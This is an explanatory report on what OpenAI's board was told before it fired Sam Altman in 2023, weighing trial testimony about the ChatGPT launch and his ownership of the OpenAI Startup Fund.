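# What OpenAI's board was and was not told before it fired Sam Altman in November 2023

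## What was OpenAI's board meant to oversee, and what evidence is there of what it knew?

In 2023 a nonprofit controlled OpenAI, the American artificial intelligence company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. On 17 November of that year, the nonprofit's board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Five days later Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving the board. The board gave no examples at the time. Former directors have since named several, including the launch of ChatGPT, the ownership of a venture fund carrying OpenAI's name and the safety reviews of models in the GPT-4 family. Altman denies trying to deceive anyone.

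### A nonprofit in charge of a company

Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit to develop advanced AI for the benefit of humanity. By 2017, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), the founders had concluded they needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers. Musk wanted control of it, the others refused, and he left the board in February 2018. OpenAI created the for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and Microsoft invested $13 billion in it between 2019 and 2023.

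The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit chose their own successors and owed their duty to its mission. Unlike an ordinary company, the nonprofit had no shareholders who could elect or replace them, so investors could put billions into its subsidiary without gaining a vote on who governed it. In announcing Altman's removal, OpenAI (2023) called the nonprofit the "overall governing body for all OpenAI activities" and said that its independent directors held no equity.

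Daniel Hemel, a New York University law professor whom OpenAI called as an expert witness in 2026, testified that for-profit affiliates are "pretty much the norm" among large nonprofits, and cited Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, as reported in KTVU's *Live updates* from the courthouse. At OpenAI, though, the business grew much larger than its nonprofit parent. Musk's lawyers argued that the nonprofit was a "shell" after 2019 because its staff and intellectual property had moved into the subsidiary. OpenAI's lawyers answered that the nonprofit still had control. On either view, most of what the directors had to judge happened inside a company that other people ran day to day.

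OpenAI's directors could approve or refuse major contracts, and they could hire and dismiss the chief executive. In 2023, for instance, they voted on an agreement under which Microsoft invested $10 billion and gained wider rights to some of OpenAI's intellectual property. They relied largely on management for the information they needed to use these powers well. Directors who do not work at a company have other jobs and learn about it through the papers and briefings that managers prepare. They can ask about a product or a contract only if they know that it exists. Three of OpenAI's most senior managers also sat on the board, including the chief executive, whom the board was supposed to supervise.

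Shivon Zilis, an OpenAI director from 2020 to 2023, testified about a proposal that OpenAI buy a large amount of energy from Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had a financial interest. According to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman*, she said that the board knew of both men's interests and that neither of them voted. Zilis nonetheless listed the proposal among the incidents that made her doubt Altman's candour, calling it "super out of left field" and a large bet on unproven technology. Her complaint was about the merits of the deal and the way it came up, rather than an undisclosed conflict of interest.

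### The directors in November 2022 and a year later

OpenAI's board had nine members when the company released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Three left during 2023, leaving the six directors of November 2023. Accounts of the launch often wrongly assume that those six were the whole board in November 2022.

| Director | Position | End of service on this board |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | 17 November 2023; rejoined in March 2024 |
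| Greg Brockman | President of OpenAI and chair of the board | 17 November 2023 |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist of OpenAI | November 2023, on Altman's return |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora | Stayed on |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | November 2023, on Altman's return |
| Helen Toner | Researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology | November 2023, on Altman's return |
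| Reid Hoffman | Co-founder of LinkedIn, venture investor | March 2023 |
| Shivon Zilis | Executive at Musk's company Neuralink | March 2023 |
| Will Hurd | Former Republican congressman from Texas | Summer 2023 |

Hoffman left to avoid conflicts with his investments in other AI companies, and Hurd left to run for president. The three seats were still empty in November. The six remaining directors are the "prior board" of the later disputes. Its independent directors are D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, who did not work at OpenAI.

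Because of these departures, people from outside the company went from holding six of nine seats when ChatGPT came out to three of six a year later. OpenAI's statement of 17 November described the majority of the board as independent. That was true of the four directors left after the removals, but not of the six in office that morning. To dismiss Altman, the independent directors needed the vote of one of the three insiders, and Sutskever joined them. Those four votes would not have been a majority on the nine-member board.

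In November 2022 the board also included Hoffman, Hurd and Zilis, so a claim that "the board" did not know something then is also a claim about them. A statement by one of the six later directors about what she herself heard does not settle what those three had heard.

Zilis had also not told her colleagues that Musk was the father of her twins, who were born in 2021. She had worked for him at several of his companies, and the twins are the eldest of their four children. She and Musk had agreed to keep his paternity confidential, and she told Altman and Brockman only in July 2022, after a news outlet warned her that it was about to publish the story. The board then considered whether she could remain a director and decided that she could. She testified that she did not discuss her OpenAI work with Musk while she was a director.

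### Five days in November 2023

The independent directors and Sutskever told Altman of their decision in a video call on Friday 17 November. The board wrote in its public statement that, after a "deliberative review process", it had concluded that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It said this was "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities" and that it had lost confidence in his leadership. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chair but kept him as president. Brockman resigned within hours, as Fortune (2023) reported that day.

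Over the weekend Altman's allies and OpenAI's investors pressed for his return. On Sunday night the board instead appointed Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, as its second interim chief executive, and Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. By Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Late on Tuesday 21 November the two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive under a new board of three: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chair; Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary; and D'Angelo. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. The new board soon hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the firing.

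### What *Musk v. Altman* decided

Much of the evidence about those events became public because Musk sued OpenAI over a different matter. His central claim was that Altman and Brockman had turned a charity, to which he had given $38 million, into a business that made them rich. He first sued in February 2024, withdrew the case that June without explanation and filed a similar one in federal court in August. He later added Zilis as a co-plaintiff, according to Fortune (2025).

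Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers picked three of Musk's dozens of claims for an early trial, which opened in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026. One accused the defendants of breach of charitable trust, meaning that they had used donated assets for a purpose other than the one the donor intended. Another accused them of unjust enrichment, meaning that they had kept a benefit that in fairness belonged to someone else. The third accused Microsoft of aiding the breach. Musk asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts and to make the defendants give up sums that reporters put at $134 billion to $150 billion.

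The jurors heard 11 days of live testimony from more than 20 witnesses, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*. On 18 May they took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their role was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding at once and dismissed the claims, saying that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding.

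The ground was the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for bringing a claim. The American Bazaar gave a different cut-off date for each count: 5 August 2021 for the first, 5 August 2022 for the second and 14 November 2021 for the third. OpenAI argued that the harm Musk complained of occurred before those dates, so the jurors had to consider when the alleged wrongs took place and when Musk could have acted on them. That question did not cover what OpenAI's directors knew in 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT came out after the latest of the three dates, and the firing came a year after that.

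The jury in Musk's suit against OpenAI answered only two of the eight questions on the verdict form, enough to establish that the suit was late, according to MLex's *Jury in Musk, OpenAI trial files verdict form with US court* (2026). It did not rule on whether OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had breached the trust, although the MLex notice summarised the verdict as a finding that they "did not breach" it. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* noted that the jury also did not reach OpenAI's argument that Musk's own conduct, including attempts to hire away its staff, should bar him from relief. The jury did not have to decide whether Altman had misled the board.

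On the day of the verdict, Musk announced on social media that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and called the verdict a "calendar technicality". Despite its headline, The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) describes only this announcement, not a filed appeal. His lead lawyer, Steven Molo, said he would ask the court for permission to appeal before it had dealt with the rest of the case. Musk's antitrust claims were still open, and Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims*, described a possible second trial phase on them.

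An appeal would also depend on whether Musk met the filing deadline. Gonzalez Rogers had earlier refused to end the case on that ground because Musk offered a different timeline that put his claims within the permitted period, the Daily Journal reported. She treated the timing as a factual dispute that needed a trial. The jury's agreement with her may matter little to the higher court. Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) quotes Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, as saying that advisory verdicts technically have "no standing" there. Even a complete win for Musk on appeal would only reopen the question of whether OpenAI's leaders betrayed a charity, without producing a ruling on what Altman told the directors.

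According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*, Musk's team used the firing to attack Altman's credibility, arguing that even OpenAI's own board had not trusted him. Molo told the jurors in closing that if they did not believe Altman, the defendants "cannot win". Sarah Eddy, for OpenAI, replied that the documents and every other important witness corroborated Altman, while nobody supported Musk's account of the founding and of his donations. Her claim of corroboration should not be extended to the board's complaints, on which several witnesses contradicted Altman under oath. Neither side had to prove or disprove those complaints to win, so the lawyers had no reason to pursue each one fully.

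### The record and its witnesses

The board's statement of 17 November 2023 is the evidence closest in time to the events. All four directors who voted for the removal supported it, including Sutskever, who changed sides three days later. The statement is good evidence of what they had concluded, but it does little to establish that they were right because it contains no incident, date or document that anyone could check.

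In May 2024 Toner gave details in an interview with a TED podcast about AI and in an article she wrote with McCauley for *The Economist*. Both women had first-hand knowledge, but they were not under oath, and they were defending a decision that had nearly emptied the company and led to their departure from the board. In 2025 *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey published a much fuller account in the newspaper and in *The Optimist*, her biography of Altman. She had sources on several sides, but some are unnamed, so readers cannot always tell whose memory a detail rests on. Her reporting is most useful where later testimony or a document supports it.

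Sworn evidence became public in January 2026, when the court unsealed thousands of pages from Musk's lawsuit. They included parts of depositions (sworn questioning by lawyers before trial) that Altman, Sutskever, Brockman, Murati, Toner, McCauley and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, gave in 2025. *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Heath, 2026) reviews the material. Depositions are stronger evidence than interviews because witnesses who lie risk prosecution and lawyers for the other side can also question them. However, the witnesses were recalling conversations from two or three years earlier, and only excerpts were made public.

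Some of the same people testified again at the trial. The jurors saw Toner on video, in passages that Musk's lawyers had chosen. Zilis appeared in person, and Eddy repeatedly read out parts of her deposition that, in Eddy's view, differed from what she had just told the court. Readers of press reports on such exchanges can mistake a lawyer's question for a witness's answer. For example, Molo put it to Altman that McCauley had accused him of creating a "toxic culture of lying", and Altman replied that he was not aware of it "in those words". The phrase is Molo's in that exchange, and the judge had told the jurors that what lawyers say in their questions is not fact.

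Every important witness has something at stake. Toner had no shares to gain or lose, but shortly before the vote she had quarrelled with Altman over an October 2023 paper she co-wrote that pointed to criticism of OpenAI's safeguards. She testified that the directors had acted on a "pattern of behavior", with "no one single cause", involving his honesty and candour and his resistance to board oversight. McCauley, like Toner, voted for the removal and lost her seat over it.

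Sutskever's motives are harder to judge. Heath reported that he held $4 billion in vested OpenAI shares at the time of the firing. He risked that fortune by voting against Altman, and protecting it gave him an equally strong reason to change his mind when the company seemed about to collapse. He now runs a competing AI company. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that he confirmed at the trial that he had written a memo to the independent directors accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He said he later signed the letter for Altman's return to try to keep the company from being destroyed, which does not retract the accusation in the memo.

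Murati has also founded a rival company since leaving OpenAI. Zilis had the closest ties to Musk, the plaintiff, but parts of her testimony hurt his case. She had voted for the Microsoft agreement that Musk called the theft of the charity, and she knew of no promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. Given her ties to Musk, her testimony deserves more weight where it helps OpenAI than where it criticises Altman. On OpenAI's side, Brockman has a stake in the company worth roughly $30 billion. Taylor, the present chair, joined the board only after the firing and has only second-hand knowledge of earlier dealings.

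Altman had the most to lose, since Musk was asking the court to remove him. He testified that there had been a "breakdown of trust" between him and the board and "a big difference of opinion". He regretted what he called misunderstandings, and said, "I was not trying to deceive the Board." Directors can go without a fact because a chief executive hid it, forgot it, or thought it too small to mention, and Altman's denial covers only the first of these. Whether the directors received each disputed piece of information is therefore a separate question from why they did not, and the documents and other witnesses are better evidence on the first question than on the second.

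## Was the board told that ChatGPT was about to launch?

Toner's best-known complaint about Altman concerns the launch of ChatGPT. In a May 2024 interview on the podcast *The TED AI Show*, she said that Altman had for years made the board's job difficult by withholding information, misrepresenting events at the company and sometimes lying outright. Her first example was ChatGPT: "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (quoted in Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*).

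News reports usually replace Toner's "we" with "the board", as in Bloomberg's *Ex-OpenAI Director Says Board Learned of ChatGPT Launch on Twitter* (2024). Neither can be literally right, because three of the nine directors at the time, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, were senior managers of the company that released ChatGPT and must have known about the launch beforehand. The claim can only apply to the six outside directors: D'Angelo, Hoffman, Hurd, McCauley, Toner and Zilis. Three of those six have since testified under oath.

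### What Toner, Zilis and McCauley testified

Jurors in *Musk v. Altman* watched Toner's deposition on video on 6 May 2026. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial live for The Verge, reported that Toner found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. She said she was not surprised because she "was used to the board not being very informed about things." She concluded that Altman "was not motivated" to help the directors oversee the company.

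In these notes, she testified about what she herself saw, whereas on the podcast she also spoke for her colleagues. The difference may come from the reporters, since Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) reports that she testified about the board as a whole. Reporters also disagree about a word in her best-known line. The Verge's notes have "not being very informed", the Daily Journal puts an ellipsis where "very" would go, and Piedmont Exedra prints "not being informed". The version with "very" is probably the fullest, and it means that the directors were told too little rather than nothing.

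Piedmont Exedra's account also confuses ChatGPT with GPT-4. It says that Toner's concern about the board not knowing "beforehand" followed the release of "ChatGPT-4", and it mixes this up with a Microsoft release that had skipped a safety review. ChatGPT is the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022, and GPT-4 is a model it released in March 2023. The Verge's notes, the Daily Journal and Toner's own interview all link the Twitter story to ChatGPT. The Piedmont Exedra passage is therefore poor evidence that the board had no notice of GPT-4.

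Zilis testified in person on the same day and used stronger language. According to Robertson and colleagues, she said that the "entire board had voiced extreme concern" about ChatGPT coming out "without any semblance of board communication". This was the first concern about Altman she raised inside the company. AIChief's *Zilis says she had concerns about Altman*, which reposts a Verge courtroom entry, adds that the subject came up at a board meeting. Zilis left the board in March 2023. If she was at that meeting, the directors complained within about four months of the launch, well before they discussed removing Altman that autumn. It would then be hard to argue that they came up with the grievance later to justify the firing. Minutes of the meeting would be better evidence than her memory, but neither account of her testimony mentions any.

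Zilis was almost certainly describing complaints made after the launch. Her fuller wording, "that whole massive thing", suggests a product that had already become a phenomenon. A Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, tied her remarks to the period when OpenAI was preparing the release. That would contradict Toner, because directors who objected then would have known the launch was coming.

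"Entire board" is also too broad, because it includes Altman. She presumably meant the outside directors. Her answers in court did not always match her deposition, and Musk's lawyers were representing her, as Robertson and colleagues noted. However, Piedmont Exedra reported that OpenAI's lawyer challenged her mainly on the founders' promises, the Microsoft agreement and Musk's plans for an AI laboratory at Tesla. It did not list the launch. OpenAI may have had no answer, or may have seen no reason to spend time on a point that would not decide the case.

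McCauley's deposition supports the same account. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reported that she testified that Altman had failed to tell the board of the decision to launch ChatGPT publicly. This is the reporter's summary, and McCauley's quoted words are more general. She said the directors "did not have a high degree of confidence at all" that the information reaching them was good enough for informed decisions.

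Toner and McCauley were allies who voted together and later wrote together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from two unconnected people. Zilis had left the board eight months before the firing, so she had no vote to defend. On the day of the firing, she texted Altman her support and said she had "no idea what's going on". Her testimony calls for caution because she has ties to Musk and because Toner's version had been public for two years by the time she testified. Still, three of the six outside directors agree, and their interests differ.

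They agree on less than the headlines suggest. TechCrunch wrote of a decision to launch "publicly", and the AIChief entry of the "broad release". A director could have known that OpenAI was building a chatbot, or even that people were testing one, and still have been surprised to see it on Twitter. The reported testimony does not establish whether the six knew of the project. Only Toner is on record as having learned of the launch from Twitter.

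### The directors who have not spoken

D'Angelo, Hoffman and Hurd do not appear to have said publicly how they heard about the launch. Zilis's "entire board" would include them, but that is her description of their reaction, not their own account. Toner told the podcast that all four directors who fired Altman, including D'Angelo, had concluded that they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us". That remark is about their general view of Altman and doesn't show what D'Angelo knew in November 2022. It doesn't cover Hoffman and Hurd, who had left the board by the time of the vote.

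Critics usually blame only Altman, but Brockman and Sutskever were also directors, and either could have told the others. Sutskever later wrote a long memo accusing Altman of dishonesty, yet if the three witnesses are right, he too did not tell the outside directors about ChatGPT before it launched. Keeping the board informed is mainly the chief executive's job, so Brockman's and Sutskever's silence does not excuse Altman. But it suggests that nobody in OpenAI's leadership thought the board needed to be told about the launch, which habit explains more easily than a plan by Altman to conceal it.

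### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment on the podcast, Hetzner reported. Taylor, by then the chair, sent the programme a statement, and The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Board Found Out About the Launch of ChatGPT on Twitter* quoted him as "disappointed that Ms. Toner continues to revisit these issues". He added that, according to the outside review, the firing was not about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances.

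The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noticed that Taylor had not disputed what Toner said, and in *OpenAI: Helen Toner Speaks* (2024) he thought Taylor's statement looked "awfully close to a corroboration". That is too generous to Toner, because the chair of a company has good reasons to avoid arguing over details with a former director, whatever the facts are.

Taylor and Summers gave a fuller answer in *The Economist* later that week. The Star's *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024) described it as a response to Toner and McCauley's article in the same magazine the previous Sunday. Taylor and Summers wrote that they "do not accept the claims" Toner and McCauley had made about events at OpenAI. According to a passage that a reader posted under Mowshowitz's article, they also wrote that OpenAI had released ChatGPT "as a research project" to learn how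 useful its models were in conversation, and that it used GPT-3.5, a model that had already been available for more than eight months.

In the passage, Taylor and Summers explain why the launch might have seemed minor, but they do not say that anyone told the directors about it. Neither was on the board in 2022, but they chaired the committee that oversaw WilmerHale's review, and by their account the firm went through more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. An email or board paper announcing the launch would have been the obvious thing to cite. They cited none, which is modest evidence that none existed. However, they may have wanted to keep internal documents private, and a conversation between Altman and a director would have left no document to find.

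Altman testified on 12 May 2026. The courtroom notes of Lopatto and Field (2026) do not record him being asked, or saying, whether the board was told about ChatGPT before its launch. He said that when the directors fired him, they told him only that he had not been consistently candid and refused to explain further. If that is right, none of them raised the ChatGPT complaint with him that day.

Molo, Musk's lawyer, asked mostly about Altman's character. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Molo opened the cross-examination by asking whether Altman was completely trustworthy, and Altman replied, "I believe so." When Molo asked whether he had misled people in business, Altman answered, "I do not think so," according to DW, the German broadcaster. Molo spent more than ten minutes on people who had called Altman a liar, until the judge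 wanted him to move on. Altman's answers cover ChatGPT only by implication. Asking him when he first mentioned the launch to Hoffman or Hurd would have produced more useful evidence. The Reuters report in The Standard says Brockman testified about the founders' conflicts over growth and control, and it quotes nothing from him on what the directors knew.

### How small did the launch look at the time?

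OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT supports the claim that the company expected little from it. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT as a "sibling" of InstructGPT, an earlier model that follows written instructions, and said it wanted users' feedback on ChatGPT's strengths and weaknesses. The Verge's *ChatGPT started a new kind of AI race* (2023) called the post "a hilarious case study in underselling" and said nobody had seen ChatGPT coming, "Not even OpenAI." The article was published in March 2023, more than a year before Toner's interview, so its writer was not taking sides in the argument about the board.

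Some of the sworn evidence supports this. Murati, who criticised Altman sharply elsewhere in her deposition, testified that when OpenAI developed its GPT models, there was no sense that they could become commercial products. Altman called 2023 "the beginning of the inflection" because the company realised after ChatGPT's release that it would need far more computing power.

ChatGPT exceeded the low expectations within a week. *ChatGPT In the News*, a set of university course slides by Gernsbacher, reproduces a tweet of Monday 5 December 2022 in which Altman announced that ChatGPT had passed one million users since its launch on Wednesday. When someone asked whether it would stay free, Altman replied that OpenAI would have to make money from it somehow, since "the compute costs are eye-watering". By then ChatGPT was a large expense, and OpenAI had not settled how to pay for it. The research-preview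 argument can explain why the directors heard nothing on 29 November, but not any silence after 5 December. The reported testimony does not establish when management first briefed the board on ChatGPT, which may matter more than how Toner first saw it.

The argument from GPT-3.5 is weaker. Programmers could already use that model through an API, which let their own software send requests to it, but ChatGPT put a related model on a free web page where anyone could talk to it. An anonymous Twitter post had cited the API against Toner, just as Taylor and Summers cited the eight months. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection* that the consumer product was different because it typed its answers word by word and gave a false impression of being human. The board, he wrote, "should have been apprised that this was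 in the works".

Marcus relied partly on hindsight, citing an essay on "counterfeit people" that the philosopher Daniel Dennett wrote after ChatGPT had gone viral. But anyone could have drawn the basic distinction between the model and a public chatbot in November 2022. Eight months of use by programmers was some reassurance that the model itself was not dangerous. It was little help in predicting how the general public would use a chatbot, what serving them would cost or how competitors would react, and a board might reasonably have asked about all of these.

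### Should the directors have had notice?

No rule requiring OpenAI's management to tell the board about a product launch appears to have become public. In the reports of their testimony, the three directors complained of poor communication, but none cited a bylaw, resolution or written policy. Apart from a chief executive's general legal duties, the complaint therefore rests on what a board could normally expect to be told.

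Mowshowitz, who otherwise sided firmly with Toner, thought the omission "nowhere near as crazy as it now sounds". He believed that a company should tell its board about new products, even research previews, but that people cut corners. He called the omission, taken alone, a "serious process failure but ultimately not that big a deal". That is a fair judgement by the standards of November 2022. Telling the directors would have taken one email, and OpenAI's board had an unusually broad duty to the public, but management expected a minor release, and related models were already in use.

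What the directors usually heard also matters. Leaving out ChatGPT would look deliberate if OpenAI routinely briefed them on its releases, and at least odd if their meetings that autumn covered smaller matters than a public chatbot. But Toner's remark that she was used to hearing little suggests that the board seldom got such news. That would be a worse failure of oversight overall, though it would make this launch less unusual.

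If the directors had been told in advance, they could have asked how OpenAI had tested the chatbot, how it would handle misuse and what would happen if demand exceeded the forecast. Toner testified that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", with no clear-cut test of safety. If so, a decision to release one depends partly on judgement, which outside directors can usefully question even without technical training.

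The directors would probably not have stopped the launch. Nothing in the reported testimony suggests that the board approved products one by one. If it had voted and the three executives on the board had supported their own product, five of the six outside directors would have had to oppose what management was describing as a modest experiment. Their later conduct makes that unlikely. Even Zilis voted for the Microsoft agreement in 2023, despite her "extreme concern".

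Without notice of the launch, the directors mainly missed out on a forecast. To give notice, management would have had to tell them how many users it expected, what it would spend and which risks it had considered. Within a week, the directors could have compared the forecast with the actual million users and very large computing bill, and asked what management planned to do next.

### Omission or deception

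On the evidence so far, the outside directors who have testified did not hear from management that ChatGPT was about to launch, and no witness is reported to have contradicted them. Altman has called his troubles with the board "misunderstandings", but the word does not describe this episode well, because the directors' complaint is that management did not tell them about the launch beforehand.

To deceive the directors, Altman would have had to say something false about OpenAI's plans or keep quiet in order to leave them ignorant. The reported testimony contains no example of a director asking about coming releases and getting a false answer, or of Altman promising notice and then failing to give it. He could not have hoped to hide a public website for long. He could have wanted to avoid questions until it was too late to delay the launch, but the witnesses offered no direct evidence of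 that. Toner inferred under oath that he lacked the motivation to help the board, which is a charge of indifference rather than deception.

Helen Toner said on the podcast that Altman could always find an "innocuous-sounding explanation" for any single incident, and that the directors stopped believing him only after years of such incidents. For ChatGPT, the innocuous explanation is plausible, and reporting from March 2023 supports it. The best evidence against it would be a message from autumn 2022 in which Altman or a colleague discussed whether to tell the directors, but the accounts of the testimony mention no such message.

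## Did the board know that Altman owned the OpenAI Startup Fund?

Toner's next example on the podcast was the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund that invested in young AI companies under OpenAI's name. OpenAI announced the fund in 2021, but according to Toner, Altman did not tell the directors that it belonged to him, while repeatedly describing himself as "an independent board member with no financial interest in the company". *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show*, which checks her claims one by one, quotes her statement.

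She was accusing Altman of not telling the board that he owned the fund, and of repeatedly making the misleading claim that he had no financial interest in OpenAI. There is good evidence that he didn't tell the board. The evidence about what he claimed is thinner, and whether the claim was misleading depends partly on whether owning this fund gave him a financial interest in OpenAI.

### How the fund worked

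A venture fund is normally a partnership. Its limited partners, which might be pension funds, universities or large companies, promise money and pay it in when the fund needs it. They have little say in how the fund spends it. A general partner picks the startups, negotiates the price and decides when to sell the shares. If another company buys a startup, or the startup goes public, the limited partners get back what they put in plus most of the profit. The general partner usually keeps around 20% of the profit, which investors call carried interest, and charges a yearly fee of around 2% of the money promised.

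A fund's general partner is usually a small company rather than a person, and whoever controls that company controls the fund. The Startup Fund's legal name was OpenAI Startup Fund I, LP, and Altman controlled its general partner, a company called OpenAI Startup Fund GP I, LLC. Non-GAAP's *OpenAI Startup Fund*, a newsletter article that traces both entities through public filings, describes the general partner as running the fund's daily business and being liable for its debts.

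The fund reported in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 24 May 2023 that it had raised $175 million from 14 investors since 29 October 2021. Some reports wrongly give that total as the amount the fund launched with. Its investments included Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, the video editor Descript and the language-learning app Speak.

In a typical corporate venture fund, the company invests its own money, owns the fund and keeps the profits, so its board can ask about the investments as it would about any other part of the business. Altman once called the Startup Fund a "corporate venture fund", according to Axios' *Sam Altman owns OpenAI's venture capital fund* (2024), but its money came from outside limited partners, including Microsoft, and none came from OpenAI. Axios considered outside money unusual in a corporate fund but not unique. It was stranger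 that Altman owned the fund, rather than OpenAI or its nonprofit.

Fortune (2024) reported that, according to regulatory filings, Altman owned more than 75% of the OpenAI Startup Fund. The percentage presumably describes his ownership of the entities that managed the fund. It cannot be his share of the fund's $175 million, since OpenAI says he invested none of his own money.

### How the ownership came out

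The directors seem to have found out by accident. According to TBPN Digest (2025), one of them overheard someone mention the fund at a dinner party in summer 2023, and the board later discovered that Altman personally owned it. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* adds that the directors were surprised, and that under this arrangement OpenAI's investors would receive none of the fund's profits. Both are summaries, probably of Hagey's reporting for *The Wall Street Journal*, so they count as one source.

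A deposition from Musk's lawsuit appears to identify the director as D'Angelo. Rude Vulture's *Open AI CEO Claimed He was Doing It Because He loves it* quotes the testimony without naming the witness. According to the testimony, entrepreneurs and investors at a gathering asked D'Angelo about possible conflicts of interest, and he then contacted the other directors. The witness said that in the discussion that followed, "we learned that Sam was the owner of the fund". Rude Vulture is a weak source, but the quotation is specific and broadly fits the dinner-party story. The two versions differ on whether D'Angelo overheard the remark or was questioned himself. Neither version shows who confirmed the ownership to the directors. If Altman did so candidly when asked, that would count in his favour.

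The directors could have learned of Altman's role from the fund's securities filing of May 2023, which anyone can find online. It lists him as "Manager of the General Partner", so he was not hiding the role from the regulator or from anyone who looked. But a director has little reason to search securities filings for the owner of a fund that carries the company's name, because the natural assumption is that the company owns it.

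*The New York Times*, as quoted by Non-GAAP, reported that some directors worried Altman was using the fund "to skirt accountability from OpenAI's nonprofit governance structure". This concern is about control, so it would apply even if Altman made no money from the fund.

Altman's ownership of the fund became public after the firing. The Information, a technology news site, says it was the first to report it, and Axios published its own account on 15 February 2024. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company had wanted to start quickly and putting the fund in Altman's name was "the easiest way to do that due to our structure". The spokesperson said OpenAI had always meant the arrangement to be temporary.

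Axios asked whether Altman could have kept the fund if he had stayed fired, and whether any contract prevented it. OpenAI did not answer the question about a contract. It said it might need to re-examine its governance before changing the fund, and that its priority was to establish a new board.

Within weeks, control of the fund passed to Ian Hathaway, who, according to Quartz, had been a partner in it since its launch in 2021 and had led its investments in Harvey and Speak. Altman no longer owned or controlled the fund, according to its SEC filing dated 29 March 2024, which Hu reported for Reuters in *OpenAI removes Sam Altman’s ownership of its Startup Fund*. By then OpenAI had appointed new directors and announced a stronger conflict-of-interest policy. The temporary arrangement had lasted 29 months, counting from the start date in the fund's own filing.

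### Control, money and the duty to tell

OpenAI and Altman accept that he legally controlled the fund but deny that he gained from it. OpenAI spokesperson Steve Sharpe told Fortune that Altman would not receive any financial benefit, and in April 2024 the company said the structure involved "no personal investment or financial interest from Sam". In May 2026 Altman testified that he had never received any money from the fund, according to Lopatto and Field's courtroom notes.

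Altman's reported answer that he had received nothing leaves open whether he was owed anything. Venture funds often pay carried interest years after they invest, so a general partner can be owed a share long before receiving a payment. OpenAI's statements deny that he had a right to any money from the fund. The fund's partnership agreement would resolve the question, because it should specify who was to receive the fee and the carried interest.

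On ordinary terms, the management fee and profit share would have been considerable. A 2% fee on $175 million is $3.5 million a year. The Decoder's *Sam Altman has handed over control of OpenAI startup fund* put the fund's gross assets at more than $325 million by spring 2024. A 20% share of the $150 million difference would be worth $30 million if all of it were profit, though a gross asset figure can't establish that. OpenAI said Altman was to get none of this, and he repeated under oath that he had been paid nothing. No reported testimony contradicts OpenAI's denial, so it should be believed on the public evidence.

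Control of a fund can also be useful because the person who decides which startups get money builds relationships with their founders and with the limited partners. Altman was an active investor on his own account. Mathews (2023) reported in *Sam Altman quietly got $75M from the University of Michigan* that he had raised that sum for a new venture capital fund, outside his day job. Nothing suggests that he used the Startup Fund to help his other investments, but the directors could not consider the possibility while they thought OpenAI owned the fund.

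At the trial Altman gave a more specific reason for the arrangement than OpenAI had given in 2024. He said he held the general partner position temporarily because he was the only member of the executive team without equity in OpenAI, and that there would have been "adverse tax consequences" if anyone else on the team had held it. This fits OpenAI's earlier remark about "our structure". His reason explains why the company chose Altman over another executive, but not why the owner had to be an executive rather than OpenAI itself, or why Hathaway, who was there from the start, could not have taken the role in 2021.

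If the tax explanation is right, someone at OpenAI compared the executives' tax positions before choosing Altman. That also makes it harder to explain the failure to tell the board as haste, because people who took that much care over the choice could have sent the directors a short note.

Toner and the unnamed witness both say the board did not know. OpenAI began its April 2024 description of the arrangement to Axios with "As previously communicated", but this probably refers to much the same explanation that Axios had printed in February, not to a disclosure to the board. OpenAI does not claim in its published explanations that Altman told the directors, and neither does Altman in his reported testimony.

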